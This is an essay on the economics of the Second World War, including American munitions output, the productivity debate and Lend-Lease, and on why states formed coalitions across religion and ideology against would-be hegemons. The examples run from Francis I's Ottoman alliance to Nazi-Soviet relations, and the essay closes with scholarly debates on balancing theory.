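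Raymond Goldsmith, an American wartime planner, published the munitions estimates below in 1946. They value every country's weapons at the same prices, and Mark Harrison used them to compare the war economies in *Resource mobilization for World War II* (1988).

| Output | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Munitions ($ billion, 1944 US prices)** | | | | | |
| United States | 1.5 | 4.5 | 20 | 38 | 42 |
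| Britain | 3.5 | 6.5 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Soviet Union | 5 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 14 | 16 |
| Germany | 6 | 6 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 17 |
| **Aircraft (thousands)** | | | | | |
| United States | 6.0 | 19.4 | 47.8 | 85.9 | 96.3 |
| Britain | 15.0 | 20.1 | 23.7 | 26.3 | 26.5 |
| Soviet Union | 10.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 34.9 | 40.3 |
| Germany | 10.2 | 11.8 | 15.4 | 24.8 | 39.8 |
| **Merchant ships (million gross tons)** | | | | | |
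| United States | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 11.4 | 9.3 |
| Britain | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| **Military trucks (thousands)** | | | | | |
| United States | 33 (July–December) | 184 | 620 | 622 | 597 |

In 1941 the United States made fewer munitions than Britain, Germany or the Soviet Union. In 1943 it made almost as many as all three together. Aircraft numbers understate its lead, since many American aircraft were four-engined bombers and most German aircraft in 1944 were single-engined fighters. The United States also built about 2.4 million military trucks during the war, compared with roughly 480,000 in Britain, 350,000 in Germany and 200,000 in the Soviet Union.

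Shipbuilding had the most direct effect on Britain. In 1942 the Axis sank about 7.8 million tons of Allied and neutral merchant shipping, a million more than British and American yards built. In 1943 those yards built nearly four times as much as the Axis sank.

Even without the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union made more munitions than Germany and Japan in every year from 1941. They did this partly by spending less on soldiers. By Harrison's figures, the Soviet Union spent 2.6 times as much on munitions as on military pay in 1942, while Germany spent 0.9 times as much. But some British and Soviet munitions were made with American metal and machine tools, so subtracting American output from the Allied total doesn't show what the Allies would have produced without the United States.

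### Did mobilisation make industry less productive?

Field (2023) estimated in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* that total factor productivity in manufacturing, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital, fell by 3.7 per cent a year between 1941 and 1944. After three years at that rate, factories were getting about a tenth less out of the same workers and machines. In a 2022 book, Field had already challenged the many accounts that describe American wartime production as a miracle in which industry learned to make everything faster and cheaper.

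His explanation is that companies had to switch from goods they knew well to goods they had never made. Japan's conquests cut off most natural rubber, and submarines interrupted oil shipments to the east coast. Managers hoarded scarce materials, and production lines stopped when parts ran out. Workers got better at building each weapon, but then the armed services ordered a new one.

The calculation depends on how one prices weapons. A B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as the older B-24 but flew further with more bombs. If one B-29 counts as three B-24s, the price of bombing capacity has not changed. If it counts as two, output is a third lower and the rest of the price is inflation. No market existed to settle the matter, and wartime officials assumed that munitions prices were flat. The economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced by Field's result. Field replied that comparing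 1941 with 1948, both largely peacetime years, avoids most of the problem and still yields a fall of 1.4 per cent a year. Rockoff, in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, found the book persuasively argued.

Output could rise sharply while productivity fell because the country used far more capital and labour. Government-owned plant added about 8 per cent to the capital of private manufacturers in 1941 and about 50 per cent in 1944, and more people worked longer hours. Real national output grew by 72 per cent between 1940 and 1945, according to CEPR's *The Economics of the Second World War*. If Field is right, the American advantage lay more in size and spare capacity than in efficiency, and a smaller economy, or one already at full capacity, could not have copied it.

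### What Lend-Lease delivered

By early 1941 Britain had almost run out of gold and dollars, much as it had feared in 1916. This time Congress acted before the crisis came. The Lend-Lease Act of March 1941 let the president supply any country whose defence he considered vital to the United States, without payment in cash. Lend-Lease came to about $50 billion by the end of the war. The British Empire received about $31 billion and the Soviet Union about $11 billion, or 22 per cent.

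Most of the Soviet share arrived late. American records list 17.5 million long tons of cargo shipped to the Soviet Union from the western hemisphere:

| Year | Million long tons | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 0.4 | 2% |
| 1942 | 2.5 | 16% |
| 1943 | 4.8 | 43% |
| 1944 | 6.2 | 79% |
| 1945 | 3.7 | 100% |

The trucks probably made the most difference. The United States shipped about 427,000, roughly twice what Soviet factories built during the war. Imported vehicles made up about 5 per cent of the Red Army's motor transport at the start of 1943 and about a third at the end of the war. They let Soviet infantry, guns and fuel keep up with the tanks in the long advances of 1944. Nearly 2,000 locomotives also arrived, a small addition to the roughly 25,000 the Soviet Union already had. But Soviet factories built fewer than a hundred between 1942 and 1945, because they had switched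 to making tanks and other weapons.

The United States also sent about 4.5 million tons of food, much of it tinned meat, fats and sugar. Divided equally among 12 million people in uniform over 1,400 days, that would be about 270 grams each a day, though the actual distribution was much less even. The food was rich in the protein and fat that Soviet farms could not supply after the country lost Ukraine. The Soviet Union had plenty of crude oil but could not refine enough high-octane petrol for modern aircraft. Allied deliveries of aviation petrol and blending components equalled about half of its own production.

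Western aid helped a little in the first winter, though most of it was British. The historian Alexander Hill has estimated that British tanks made up 30 to 40 per cent of the medium and heavy tanks defending Moscow in early December 1941. Soviet losses had been so great that a few hundred vehicles could make up that share.

### Economic weight, skill, air power or the eastern front?

Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, made the case for economic weight. Up to about the end of 1941, he argued, military skill and surprise let Germany and Japan beat richer opponents. When they failed to win quickly, the war became one of attrition, and the side with the larger economies won. He compared the GDP of the great powers on each side:

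| Year | Allied GDP as a multiple of Axis GDP | Soviet GDP as a multiple of German GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 1939 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 1940 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 1941 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 1942 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 1943 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 1944 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| 1945 | 5.0 | 1.1 |

Harrison's comparison of Allies and Axis uses the coalitions of 1942 throughout, so it counts the United States and the Soviet Union as Allies in 1940, when neither was fighting. His figures for individual countries make it possible to compare only those at war. In 1941 Britain had a GDP of $344 billion in 1990 dollars, while Germany, Austria, Italy and occupied France together had $715 billion. Until the Soviet Union entered the war that June, Britain therefore faced an enemy with about twice its output at home, though it could also draw on its empire. In 1942 Britain and the Soviet Union together produced $627 billion,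 against $705 billion for the same European opponents and $197 billion for Japan, so the whole Allied lead in GDP that year came from the United States.

The United States took time to turn its GDP into military strength. It devoted 11 per cent of its output to war in 1941, 32 per cent in 1942 and 43 per cent in 1943. By then its war effort, at about 600, was larger than the entire German economy, at 426. Economic size therefore explains the course of the war well for 1943–45 but poorly for the two years before, when the Axis came closest to winning.

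Richard Overy argued in *Why the Allies Won* (1995) that the balance of resources did not make victory certain, and that the Allies won because they learned to organise, equip and motivate their forces better. His best evidence is the eastern front in 1942 and 1943, when the Soviet economy was 70 per cent the size of Germany's, yet the Soviet army won at Stalingrad and Kursk. Harrison does not really dispute this, since he accepted that the share of output each side mobilised could decide the result on the eastern front. He thought it mattered far less in the west and the Pacific. Italy never put much more than a fifth of its national income into the war and Japan eventually put in three-quarters, but both lost.

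In *How the War Was Won* (2015), Phillips O'Brien argued that Allied air and sea power won the war by wrecking weapons, fuel and transport before they reached the front. He pointed out that the great powers, apart from the Soviet Union, put more of their industry into aircraft and ships than into weapons for land battles. Even at Kursk, Germany lost only a small part of a year's tank production. His argument explains a good deal about 1944, when Germany built almost 40,000 aircraft but had too little petrol to train pilots or keep them flying. It is less convincing as an explanation of why the war turned in the east. The Allies gained the upper hand over the submarines in May 1943, but they did not win control of the air over Germany until early 1944 or begin their sustained attack on its oil until that May. By May 1944 the Germans had been retreating in Russia for most of a year.

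The timing of the German defeats in 1941 and 1942 supports those who stress the eastern front. The Soviet Union had received about 2 per cent of its eventual American cargo when the Germans fell back from Moscow, and about 16 per cent by the end of 1942, when the German Sixth Army was surrounded at Stalingrad. Harrison himself called the German failure in Russia in 1941–42 decisive because it guaranteed that Germany would not achieve its aims, though he added that the scale of its defeat was still undecided.

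This distinction resolves much of the dispute. American production did little to stop Germany from winning in the east, apart from the early deliveries of 1942, whose effect is hard to judge, but it greatly affected how fast and how completely Germany lost. The Soviet army might have reached Berlin without American trucks, food and petrol, or the bombers and the landings in France that drew German forces west. But it would have taken longer, even more people would have died, and an exhausted Soviet government might have settled for its old frontier.

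### How long did the American effort take?

| Decision or event | Peak | Months between them |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of war, April 1917 | Largest monthly shipment of troops, July 1918 | 15 |
| Roosevelt's call for 50,000 aircraft a year, May 1940 | Peak of economic mobilisation, November 1943 | 42 |
| Conscription, September 1940 | The same | 38 |
| Pearl Harbor, December 1941 | The same | 23 |

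The date of the later peak comes from Field. Total munitions output was slightly higher in 1944 than in 1943, so measuring by annual output would make the lag longer. The shorter figure for 1917–18 covers raising and shipping men who used mostly French weapons. American arms production had not yet peaked when that war ended.

In the First World War, Britain, France and Italy held off the Central Powers, with Russia's help until 1917. In the Second, France fell a month after Roosevelt's request. Britain and its empire then fought Germany without another great power for a year, and from June 1941 the Soviet Union did most of the fighting on land. China tied down much of the Japanese army throughout. In 1942 the United States had about 4 million people in its armed forces, most of them still at home, while the Soviet Union had more than 11 million.

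Britain and France shortened the lag by placing large orders for American aircraft before the United States began to rearm in earnest. They also paid for new factories, which the American government could later use for its own aircraft.

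## Why did states ally across religion and ideology against the strongest power?

Under Lend-Lease, the United States sent trucks and tinned meat to the Soviet Union, whose communist government most members of Congress detested. Similar alliances recur in the wars against would-be hegemons, and Dehio's argument depends on them. The Ottoman Empire was Muslim, and Russia was first Orthodox and then communist, so states that wanted help from Europe's edges often had to accept it from governments whose beliefs they feared.

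States allied across religion and ideology because a dominant neighbour could seize their provinces even if its ruler shared their faith. A weaker or more distant enemy of that faith was a less immediate threat, and an alliance with it had to last only as long as the dominant power remained dangerous.

### Francis I and the sultan

The French king Francis I first sought Ottoman help in 1525, after Charles V captured him at Pavia. Witzel (1986), in *The Franco-Ottoman Alliance of the 16th Century*, found that from then on neither France nor the Ottomans went to war with the Habsburgs without first seeking the other's support.

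In February 1535 Francis sent an envoy, Jean de la Forêt, to Sultan Suleiman with a detailed plan. According to *No Great Glory in Chasing a Pirate* (Rodríguez-Salgado, 2020), Francis wanted money, military help and diplomatic support to regain Genoa, Milan and Asti, along with sovereignty over Flanders and Artois. In return he would help the sultan and his admiral Barbarossa take Corsica, Sardinia and Sicily. Francis would choose Sicily's new king, who would pay tribute to the sultan.

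Charles was then assembling about 25,000 men and 150 ships to drive Barbarossa out of Tunis, and Francis suspected that France was the real target. The pope's ambassador at the French court thought Francis was acting from fear more than ambition. Rodríguez-Salgado notes that a Venetian envoy expected victory at Tunis to give Charles control of Italy and Germany, then Guelders, England and Denmark, until France stood alone. But Francis also wanted Milan, and he was pleased when Suleiman reinforced Tunis, because a frightened emperor might give up the duchy.

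Francis told other Christian rulers that he was seeking a universal peace, and French diplomats called the agreement commercial. Francis also published a list of Christian embassies to the sultan, many of them sent by the Habsburgs. Charles replied that his own embassies were legitimate because he had told the pope about them first. Neither argument convinced many people. Thomas Cromwell, Henry VIII's chief minister, said that Francis would call on the Devil as well as the Turk to recover Milan. Charles also had a Muslim ally, Mulay Hassan, the deposed ruler of Tunis, whom he restored after taking the city.

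France made only modest military gains from its alliance with the Ottomans. In 1543 their fleets attacked Nice together and took the town but not its citadel. Francis I then lent the Ottomans the port of Toulon for the winter, which gave the sultan a base in the western Mediterranean. Charles V had to guard against attack from two directions. According to *France and the Levant*, French Catholics saw the alliance as sacrilegious, and the king was disappointed with its results. Some of the worst stories about the alliance are doubtful; Witzel, for example, found no support for the claim that the Turks had raided French villages for galley slaves.

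France's alliance with Suleiman made sense partly because his armies could not easily reach France but did threaten the Habsburgs. In 1529 they had besieged Vienna, where Charles V's brother Ferdinand ruled.

### Catholic France and Protestant Sweden

In January 1631 Cardinal Richelieu, the chief minister of France, agreed to pay the subsidy described earlier to Gustavus Adolphus, the Lutheran king of Sweden. The money helped Gustavus pay for an army that Sweden could not afford, and it let Richelieu support a war against the Habsburgs in Germany without yet sending a French army. *Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems* (Frendem, 2016), an Oxford thesis, describes France as mainly trying to prevent Habsburg hegemony in western Europe and Sweden as wanting to lead a federation of Protestant states.

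Richelieu had nearly lost office over his foreign policy two months earlier. A strict Catholic party at court, led by the king's mother and the minister Michel de Marillac, wanted peace with Spain and action against heresy at home. Louis XIII kept Richelieu and had Marillac arrested. Richelieu's pamphleteers argued that Spain used religion as a cover for conquest and that a king's first duty was to protect his kingdom. Cornelius Jansen, a theologian in the Spanish Netherlands, replied in 1635 that France was betraying the Church by arming heretics.

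The treaty with Sweden gave Richelieu a partial answer to such critics, since it obliged Gustavus to leave Catholic worship alone wherever he found it. But Richelieu could not control where Gustavus marched. In 1632 the Swedes invaded Bavaria, a Catholic state that France had promised the year before to defend.

### The Grand Alliance against Louis XIV

In 1685 Louis XIV ended the legal toleration of French Protestants, and perhaps 200,000 of them fled abroad. Many people in England and the Dutch Republic came to see him as the chief persecutor of Protestants. Yet when the two countries went to war with him, their most important ally was Emperor Leopold I, a devout Catholic who had persecuted Protestants in Hungary. The Dutch allied with Leopold in May 1689, and England joined that December. Catholic Spain and Savoy followed in 1690.

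Leopold was already fighting the Ottomans and could not hold the Rhine alone. The English and Dutch had money and fleets but needed German troops. Each side made religious concessions. Leopold had to accept William III, who had just taken the English throne from the Catholic James II. When James asked him for help, Leopold answered that nobody had harmed the Catholic religion more than the French, and pointed to their dealings with the Ottomans. The Protestant allies made their concession at the peace of Ryswick in 1697, which preserved Catholic worship in German districts where the French had introduced it, though several Protestant states protested.

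In public, the allies said they were defending the liberties of Europe, a cause that favoured neither church. They renewed their alliance in 1701. After James II died that year, Louis XIV recognised James's Catholic son as king of England, and the allies added redress for this to their war aims. A Catholic emperor thus helped to secure a Protestant succession in Britain, which Louis accepted at Utrecht.

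### Stalin's pact with Hitler

Britain and France were slower to ally with Moscow in 1939. In April the Soviet government proposed a full alliance against Germany, and Britain took three weeks to reply. In August the British and French sent their military negotiators by slow passenger ship, and the senior British officer arrived without written authority to sign anything. Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain had written privately in March that he profoundly distrusted Russia. The Wire's *How Fear of Communism Led to the Rise of Hitler and Nazism* calls the British establishment's mistrust of the Soviet Union "visceral" and traces it partly to the 1920s, when evidence emerged that Moscow was paying for revolution in Britain's colonies.

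Ideology was only one cause of the delay. Stalin had killed much of his own high command in 1937–38, and British officers doubted that his army could attack effectively. The Poles, like Ferdinand in Vienna, had the dangerous ally on their own border, and they refused to let Soviet troops cross their territory because they expected the troops to stay.

On 23 August 1939 Stalin signed a ten-year non-aggression pact with Hitler, whose party had built much of its appeal on hatred of communism. A secret protocol divided Poland between them and gave Stalin a free hand in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and the Romanian province of Bessarabia. Stalin regarded both sides as hostile capitalist powers, so his beliefs gave him little reason to prefer Britain and France. Siding with them would probably have meant war, while Hitler offered territory and time to rearm. Germany and the Soviet Union had also cooperated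 in the 1920s, when, as War on the Rocks recounts, the German army secretly rearmed on Soviet soil under a commander who wanted to eliminate the Polish state.

The pact embarrassed communists abroad, who had spent years campaigning against fascism and now had to oppose the war against it. It let Hitler buy Soviet grain and oil, and attack Poland and then France without a serious threat in the east. For 22 months, one of Dehio's two flanking powers helped the would-be hegemon.

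### The alliance of 1941

That ended when Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. Churchill promised the Soviet Union help in a broadcast that evening, though he insisted that he took back none of his criticism of communism. He had just told his secretary that he would say something favourable about the devil if Hitler invaded hell. In July the two governments promised not to make a separate peace. Britain gained an ally with a huge army, and the Soviet Union gained supplies and the prospect of a second front.

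Franklin Roosevelt had more persuading to do, because Pope Pius XI had forbidden Catholics to collaborate with communism in 1937 and many American Catholics opposed aid to Moscow. Roosevelt told reporters, implausibly, that the Soviet constitution guaranteed freedom of religion, and he sent an envoy to the Vatican. Some American bishops then argued that helping the Russian people was different from helping communism. Stalin made his own gestures in 1943 by dissolving the Comintern, which directed foreign communist parties, and letting the Orthodox Church elect a patriarch.

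The alliance also involved moral compromise. In April 1943 the Germans announced that they had found the graves of thousands of Polish officers at Katyn, near Smolensk. Soviet police had shot them in 1940. British officials privately thought the Soviets were probably responsible, but their government, which had gone to war over Poland, avoided saying so in public.

### When do ideological enemies ally?

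In *When Do Ideological Enemies Ally?*, the political scientist Mark Haas (2021) explains both the failure of 1939 and some of the successes with two variables. The first is regime vulnerability, the risk that a foreign ideology will spread at home and threaten the government. Leaders who feel vulnerable avoid allies who promote that ideology, even when they share an enemy. The second is ideological distance, the gap between the beliefs of two governments. Leaders compare their distance from a possible ally with their distance from the aggressor, and they also consider how close the possible ally and the aggressor are to each other.

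Haas developed the argument in a book, *Frenemies*. A Russian review of it by Eryashev and Makarycheva (2022), *Враг моего врага* ("The Enemy of My Enemy"), sets out what he expects in different situations:

| Ideological position | Expected conduct | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The aggressor is closer than the possible ally | The state is tempted to join the aggressor | Italy opposed Hitler over Austria in 1934 but had moved to his side by 1936 |
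| The aggressor and the possible ally are equally distant | Leaders disagree and delay | Britain in the 1930s |
| The aggressor is more distant than the possible ally | The alliance forms more easily | Saudi Arabia and the United States in the Cold War |
| The aggressor and the possible ally are close to each other | The state makes large concessions to keep them apart | France's approach to Russia in the 1890s |
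| The aggressor and the possible ally are far apart | The state leaves resistance to others | Britain and France before August 1939 |

The last row helps explain why the Nazi-Soviet pact did so much damage. British and French leaders thought Hitler and Stalin were too hostile to each other to make a deal, so they saw little danger in waiting.

The Franco-Russian alliance, which took effect in 1894, shows regime vulnerability having the opposite effect. Russia was an autocracy that banned the *Marseillaise*, the French republic's anthem, yet Tsar Alexander III stood bareheaded for it when a French squadron visited in 1891. Each country promised to fight Germany if Germany attacked the other, and the agreement was to last as long as Germany's alliance with Austria-Hungary and Italy. Russia also gained access to French loans. According to Eryashev and Makarycheva, French conservatives did not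 fear that tsarism would spread to France. They used the alliance against the socialists, telling voters that a left-wing government would endanger it.

Eryashev and Makarycheva point out that ideology and perceptions are hard to measure, but they say it would count against Haas's theory if a state allied with an ideological enemy against an aggressor whose beliefs were close to its own. Haas built his theory on modern cases. If religion counts as ideology, however, Francis I and Richelieu both did this when they joined non-Catholics against the Catholic Habsburgs.

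Regime vulnerability explains these older cases better than ideological distance. A treaty with the sultan was unlikely to lead many people in France to convert to Islam. French Protestants were a more serious risk, but Richelieu had captured their stronghold of La Rochelle in 1628 and taken away their other fortified towns in 1629, before he began paying Sweden.

### Do shared beliefs predict alliances?

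Frendem tested this on the European great powers from 1823 to 1913. He recorded whether each pair of powers had an alliance in each year, which gave 1,175 pair-years. His strict definition of an alliance includes only promises of military support, while a broader one also includes looser agreements. He measured ideological distance as the difference between two governments' scores on a standard democracy scale. This difference ranges from 0 for identical regimes to 20 for opposites.

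| Measure | Strict definition | All alliances |
|---|---|---|
| Average ideological difference between allies | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Average difference between non-allies | 7.2 | 7.7 |
| Difference when a given pair was allied | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| Difference when a given pair was not allied | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| Share of years with an alliance, same religion | 12% | 25% |
| Share of years with an alliance, different religions | 16% | 38% |

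The first two rows suggest that states with similar governments ally more often. But some pairs may have had similar governments and also allied for other reasons, such as geography. To account for this, the next two rows compare each pair's allied years with its other years. In this comparison, pairs were no more likely to be allied when their governments were similar, and under the strict definition they were less likely to be. The Franco-Russian alliance contributes to that last result, because France was a republic when it finally allied with the tsar.

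Frendem concluded that neither ideology nor religion had an important influence on these alliances. His model based on power and geography predicted 140 of the 175 pair-years of alliance, though it also predicted 89 that did not exist.

The religious result depends heavily on one pair, Protestant Prussia (later Germany) and Catholic Austria, which were allied in about 78 of the 91 years. Without that pair, the strict figure for powers of different religions falls from 16 per cent to about 8 per cent, below the figure for powers that shared a religion. The ideological comparison has a similar weakness, since seven of the fifteen pairs never had a strict alliance. The period also contains no bid for hegemony, so the tables describe alliance choices made under less pressure than Francis I or Churchill faced. The tables contain no evidence that alliances required shared beliefs, but they cannot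 show how much differences in belief delayed them.

### What happened after victory

The Franco-Ottoman alliance never won a decisive victory, and Francis suspended it when it suited him. In 1544 he made peace with Charles and promised troops against the Turks. His son Henry II revived the alliance, and according to *Franco-Ottoman Diplomacy during the French Wars of Religion, 1559-1610* (2020), the French court kept pursuing it even while Catholics and Protestants fought each other in France.

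The other partnerships changed once the common enemy was weaker. Sweden and France both gained German territory in 1648, but in 1668 Sweden joined England and the Dutch in an alliance to stop Louis XIV. Britain abandoned Leopold's son, Emperor Charles VI, before the war against Louis ended. Charles was the allies' candidate for the Spanish throne, and when he inherited Austria in 1711, an allied victory threatened to unite the two Habsburg inheritances again. British troops stopped fighting in 1712, and in 1716 Britain made an alliance with France. The alliance between Russia and France ended before they could win, when the Bolsheviks left the war. In 1918 the Bolsheviks also repudiated the tsar's debts, many of them owed to French savers.

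In 1945 the victors were already quarrelling over Poland, and within four years the United States, Britain and France had formed NATO against the Soviet Union. Phillips O'Brien (2025) observed in *Could Allies Decide the Future of the Indo-Pacific?* that the Soviet Union could keep its new east European allies loyal only by force, which greatly reduced what they added to its strength. Ideology deepened this break, but governments with more in common had also fallen out after a victory. In January 1815, before Napoleon's final defeat, Britain and Austria signed a secret treaty with the restored French monarchy against their own allies, Russia and Prussia.

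## How regularly did coalitions form against the strongest land power?

Napoleon's landing in France on 1 March 1815 interrupted the quarrel behind the secret treaty of January. Twelve days later the powers meeting in Vienna declared him an outlaw, and on 25 March Britain, Austria, Russia and Prussia each promised 150,000 men to fight him. These four powers had been fighting France in various combinations since 1792, but they had not all fought it at the same time until August 1813. If states always reacted to a would-be hegemon as quickly as they did in 1815, Europe could have protected itself without outside help.

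### Why survival might be enough

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known modern argument that states reliably balance against the strongest power in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). His summary, quoted by Schweller in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), was that in international politics "success leads to failure". He reasoned that no authority stands above states, so each has to look after its own security. A state that helps the strongest power win will then depend on that power's goodwill. It is safer on the weaker side, which needs its help more and is less able to dominate it. Governments can therefore end up in the same coalition without caring about one another or about Europe as a whole.

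Whether Europe's own states were strong enough to match the leading power depended partly on its share of their total strength. Suppose there are five great powers and the four weaker ones are equally strong. If the leader holds a share *s* of the total, each of the others holds (1 − *s*) ÷ 4, so it takes 4*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) of them to match the leader.

| Leader's share | Share of each other power | Others needed to match the leader |
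|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 1 |
| 33% | 17% | 2 |
| 40% | 15% | 3 |
| 50% | 12.5% | All 4 |

If one of five powers holds a third of their combined resources and the other four are equal, any three of those four can together outmatch it, but if its share rises to half, all four must combine just to match it. The leading power increases its share through conquest because it gains the recruits and taxes of the states it defeats. A coalition that forms late therefore needs a larger proportion of the other independent states to join, and fewer of them remain.

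### How often coalitions formed

In *Hegemonic Threats and Great-Power Balancing in Europe, 1495–1999* (2005), Jack Levy and William Thompson compared the leading land power's share of the great powers' military strength with the alliances that other great powers made against it. Coalitions became likely once the leader held about a third of the total. They restated the result in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), writing that the great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to hegemony, but not against weaker leaders.

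This threshold makes sense because, in the example above, a leader with a third of the total is twice as strong as any other single power, so a neighbour can no longer hope to contain it alone. The result also supports the claim that European states resisted dominance more than chance would explain.

It does not show that coalitions formed every time, or soon enough. Napoleon was surely above any such threshold between 1807 and 1812, yet Britain was the only great power at war with him for most of those years. No coalition formed against Prussia between 1864 and 1871 either, perhaps because Bismarck justified each war in terms that the other powers could accept. Alliances are also an imperfect measure of resistance, since even Prussia's subsidy treaty of 1794 looks like balancing on paper, though Prussia did little under it.

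### Why the leading sea power met less resistance

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that over five centuries states allied against the strongest naval power much less often than against the strongest land power. As naval power became more concentrated, coalitions against the leading naval power became fewer and smaller, while alliances with it became larger and more frequent. Roughly the opposite happened on land.

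Levy and Thompson explain the difference by what each kind of power wants and can do. Sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory, and they are less able to take that territory. After Trafalgar the British navy could stop French trade and seize French colonies, but the British army could not have marched on Vienna. Austria had little to fear from British supremacy at sea and could use British money.

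This applies only to relations between great powers. Britain conquered much of India during the wars with France, so the rulers of Mysore and the Marathas had good reason to fear a sea power. There were exceptions even in Europe. France joined the American war against Britain in 1778 and Spain followed in 1779. In 1780 Russia organised a league of neutral states to resist British searches of their ships.

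In an exchange with Levy and Thompson in 2011, the political scientist David Blagden objected that they had attributed an effect of geography to naval strategy. Britain and the United States, the leading sea powers of the last three centuries, lay across water from the other great powers. The water protected them from invasion and made it harder for them to invade anyone else. On this view, their neighbours would have been fairly relaxed about them whatever strategy they chose.

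In their reply, Levy and Thompson kept their distinction between land and sea powers. Two earlier sea powers, Portugal and the Dutch Republic, offer some support, since both had land borders and neither tried to dominate the continent. So does Japan in the 1930s, an island state whose conquests on the Asian mainland eventually brought a large coalition against it. But most lists contain only four leading sea powers since 1494, of which Britain and the United States were insular and Portugal and the Dutch Republic were not. That is too few to separate the effects of strategy and geography with any confidence. Dehio's argument is compatible with either explanation, since his main sea powers had both a maritime strategy and an insular position.

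Blagden also objected that Levy and Thompson had counted alliances but not arms build-ups. Germany made no great-power alliance against Britain before 1914, but from 1898 it built the world's second-largest fleet, largely to gain leverage over Britain. Levy and Thompson had set out to explain alliances, and arms programmes are harder to interpret because governments build warships for several reasons at once. Their finding about coalitions still holds, but it cannot show that other states were content to leave the leading sea power unchallenged.

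### When land power and sea power peaked

Thompson's earlier test of Dehio concerned timing. He compared the concentration of land power in Europe with the concentration of naval power worldwide from 1494 to 1945. He drew his army figures from about 150 sources because some older lists exaggerated the size of early armies. For navies, he counted state-owned, armed ocean-going ships until 1654, ships of the line until 1859, and first-class battleships after that. He also included naval spending from 1816 to smooth out the effects of sudden changes in technology.

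An anonymous reviewer found it odd that land and sea power peaked at different times, since a sea power that is supposed to check a land power should be strong when the land power is. Thompson answered that a continental state rises while the leading sea power is in relative decline, and that the danger from the continent then prompts naval power to concentrate again. He thought sea powers declined because they lost their lead in technological innovation, whereas continental powers exhausted themselves in battle.

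If this sequence is right, the leading sea power was usually below its peak strength when a bid began, so another power had to hold out while it recovered. That fits the slow American build-up in both world wars. But the naval peaks were partly a result of victory. When the British navy captured or destroyed French and Spanish ships, Britain's share of the world's warships rose even if it built none.

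### Schroeder's attack

Paul Schroeder, an American historian of European diplomacy, thought Waltz and his followers had the history wrong. In *Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory* (1994), he reviewed about three centuries of European politics and found that threatened states often did something other than balance.

| Response | What the state does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Stays neutral or keeps quiet and hopes the danger passes | Prussia, 1795–1806 |
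| Transcending | Tries to end the danger through law or a wider settlement | Small German states in 1785, which appealed to the law of the Empire and tried to form a union |
| Bargaining | Makes a deal with the strong state | William III's treaties with Louis XIV to divide the Spanish inheritance |
| Bandwagoning | Joins the strong state | Smaller powers that sided with Peter the Great after Poltava to share in Sweden's empire |

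Schroeder also doubted that fear of a hegemon explained some of the standard examples of balancing. He argued that England entered the War of the Spanish Succession for colonial and commercial gains. If so, a count of coalitions can include alliances that states joined for other reasons.

The political scientists Colin and Miriam Elman answered Schroeder in an exchange of letters, *History vs. Neo-realism* (Elman, Elman and Schroeder, 1995). They said he had confused Waltz's theory with neorealism, the wider family of theories that explain how states act by their need for security in a world without a government. Some of these theories predict that balancing will be uncommon. Robert Gilpin, for example, thought that weaker states often leave a hegemon alone because they expect any challenge to fail. The Elmans also pointed out that most of the states in Schroeder's examples were responding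 sensibly to danger. The small German states of 1785 turned to law because they had no armies that could stop Austria or Prussia.

The Elmans added that Waltz never predicted that every state would balance. When there are several great powers, each may leave the balancing to others, and governments may respond badly to danger for domestic reasons. But the Elmans conceded that if states rarely balance overall, Waltz's theory has a real problem. They wanted to keep it until someone produced a better one.

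Schroeder replied that his critics had saved neorealism by counting every possible kind of conduct as consistent with it, so that no historical evidence could count against it. He borrowed the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's phrase "not even wrong", declared victory and said he would not discuss the subject further, at least in that journal.

Schroeder has the stronger argument about Europe's bids for hegemony. If hiding, bargaining and joining the stronger side are all rational ways to survive, the wish to survive is not enough to produce a coalition. But he chose his cases to illustrate a point, so they don't show how common balancing was. His evidence is also easier to reconcile with Levy and Thompson's than the tone of the debate suggests. Two or three powers that combine against the leader make a coalition even if several others stay out, and Schroeder was mostly interested in those others.

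### Did states join Napoleon willingly?

Much of the argument has concerned France between 1792 and 1815, and both sides can find evidence in the record of who was fighting.

| Period | Great powers at war with France | The others |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1793 to April 1795 | Britain, Austria, Prussia | Russia hostile but not fighting |
| April 1795 to October 1797 | Britain, Austria | Prussia neutral, Russia not fighting |
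| 1799 | Britain, Austria, Russia | Prussia neutral |
| Autumn 1805 | Britain, Austria, Russia | Prussia wavered, then accepted Hanover from Napoleon |
| October 1806 to July 1807 | Britain, Prussia, Russia | Austria neutral |
| April to October 1809 | Britain, Austria | Prussia neutral, Russia allied to France |
| June to December 1812 | Britain, Russia | Austria and Prussia sent troops with Napoleon |
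| August 1813 to April 1814 | All four | None |

Coalitions kept forming against revolutionary and Napoleonic France, but until 1813 at least one of the other four great powers (Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia) was always missing. In the 21 years between Britain's entry into the war and Napoleon's first abdication, all four fought together for about eight months.

In *Balancing, Stability, and War* (1996), Richard Rosecrance and Chih-Cheng Lo called it a mystery that states did not balance consistently against Napoleonic France. They should have done so, because France was obviously dangerous, its opponents had more resources between them, and they thought military conditions favoured the defence. As Whiteneck summarises their answer, France dealt with its opponents separately, combining threats with rewards for staying out of British-led coalitions. Each French victory made the next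 threat more believable, and a government that took the reward got an outcome it could tolerate.

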